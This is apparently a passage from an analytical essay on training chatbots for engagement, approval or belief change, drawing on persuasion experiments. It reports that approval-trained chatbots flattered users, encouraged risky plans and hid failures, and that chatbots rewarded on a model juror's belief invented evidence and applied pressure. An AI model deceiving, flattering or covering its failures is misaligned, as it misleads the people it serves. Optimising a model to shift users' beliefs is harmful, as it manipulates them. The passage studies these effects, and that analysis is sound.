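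It's unclear how much of this would happen with human listeners. A plea to "update your belief" makes sense when the listener is a program that has to report a number, but it would probably sound strange to a human juror. In the British conversations, false claims gave chatbots no detectable advantage with people. But a person who knows nothing about a case can't easily spot invented evidence either. The same Qwen model also played the juror and identified the prosecutors' tactics, so any blind spots it had could have affected both results.

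### Belief change and engagement side by side

The table compares these experiments with the earlier ones on engagement and approval.

| What training rewarded | What the chatbots did more of | What the researchers measured | In whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who kept chatting on Chai's app | Kept users in conversation and brought them back | Messages and retention | App users |
| High ratings | Agreed with users, encouraged risky plans and hid failures | Harmful replies | Simulated users |
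| Changed political opinions | Made factual claims, slightly more of them inaccurate | Opinions before and after | Paid survey participants |
| A juror's belief in guilt | Invented evidence and applied pressure | Stated probability of conviction | A language model |

The signals differ most in what they reward when a user disagrees. In the British experiments, conversations moved people who were initially opposed by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Opponents have further to move on the scale, so a reward for changing opinions is largest when the chatbot persuades them. A chatbot trained on approval usually gets more reward by agreeing with them. Rewarding belief change also encourages a chatbot to make supporters surer, but someone who starts at 90 can gain only 10 points.

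Approval could still be a usable substitute if people liked the messages that persuaded them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message and being persuaded by it often go together in earlier research, but that making people view a message more favourably doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. The ratings in the conspiracy experiments are an example.

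These comparisons are all loose, because none of the experiments trained the same model on engagement in one group and on belief change in another, then measured beliefs in both. Chai's chatbot was an older, smaller model that played fictional characters for people who had come for company, while the British chatbots discussed politics with people who had signed up for a survey.

The chatbots' instructions are the most serious confound. Chai's chatbot had no opinion to promote, while the British ones were told to persuade before any reward model was involved. If Chai had told its chatbot to argue for a policy, the chatbot might have persuaded some users even with replies selected for keeping people talking. Without instructions to argue, the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested might have written drafts with little persuasion for the reward model to select. The difference between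 the results therefore can't be attributed to the training signal alone.

### Persuading people who can leave

Participants in the British experiments could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people found the conversations engaging. Many probably did, but participants had also already set aside time for a study, and some may have thought the researchers wanted a proper discussion.

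A study that pays people to take part secures much of what McGuire calls reception in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues call getting people to stay a critical bottleneck for persuasion in the real world. They cite preliminary work suggesting that long conversations full of information, which persuade best, may also be the hardest to get people to have.

A persuader may not need a long conversation, though. The 200-word message by GPT-4o had about 71% of the effect of a conversation with it, and the one by GPT-4.5 had 66%. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies, although the British experiments were much larger and so better able to detect a difference. A chatbot that made its case in a single reply,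 before the user lost interest, might achieve most of the effect of a longer conversation. It would still have to get the user to read that reply and, in ordinary use, to bring up a subject on which it had something to argue.

A developer who wanted to persuade ordinary users would therefore have to take their attention into account, but adding an engagement reward is a poor way to do that. The following example compares three chatbots using invented results and assumes that people who leave don't change their minds.

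| Chatbot | Users who stay | Change among those who stay | Average change among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everyone | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Argues gently | 60% | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| Argues hard | 20% | 8 points | 1.6 points |

Training on engagement favours a chatbot that agrees with everyone. Training on belief change favours one that argues forcefully if the developer surveys only people who finish the conversation, and one that argues gently if the survey also includes people who left. Surveying everyone already accounts for whether people stay, because the chatbot gets no credit for arguments they left before hearing.

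The developer might nevertheless add a bonus for each user who stays. If the bonus is worth 5 points of belief change, the gentle arguer totals 6.0 and the agreeable chatbot 4.5. At 10 points the totals are equal. At 15 points they are 12.0 and 13.5, so training would favour the agreeable chatbot, which persuades nobody. A small bonus could still be useful, because belief surveys are expensive and the developer can see immediately from the log when users leave.

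The British reward model only partly accounted for attention. The researchers also surveyed people who stopped early, so a reply that ended a conversation before the best arguments would tend to get a lower score. But everyone in the model's training data had agreed to at least two turns, so it had no examples of people who close the app as soon as they see an argument.

If a chatbot's effect on beliefs fades by 60% within a month, later conversations could renew it, but only for users who come back. A developer who measured belief change over several months would then also have a reason to value retention.
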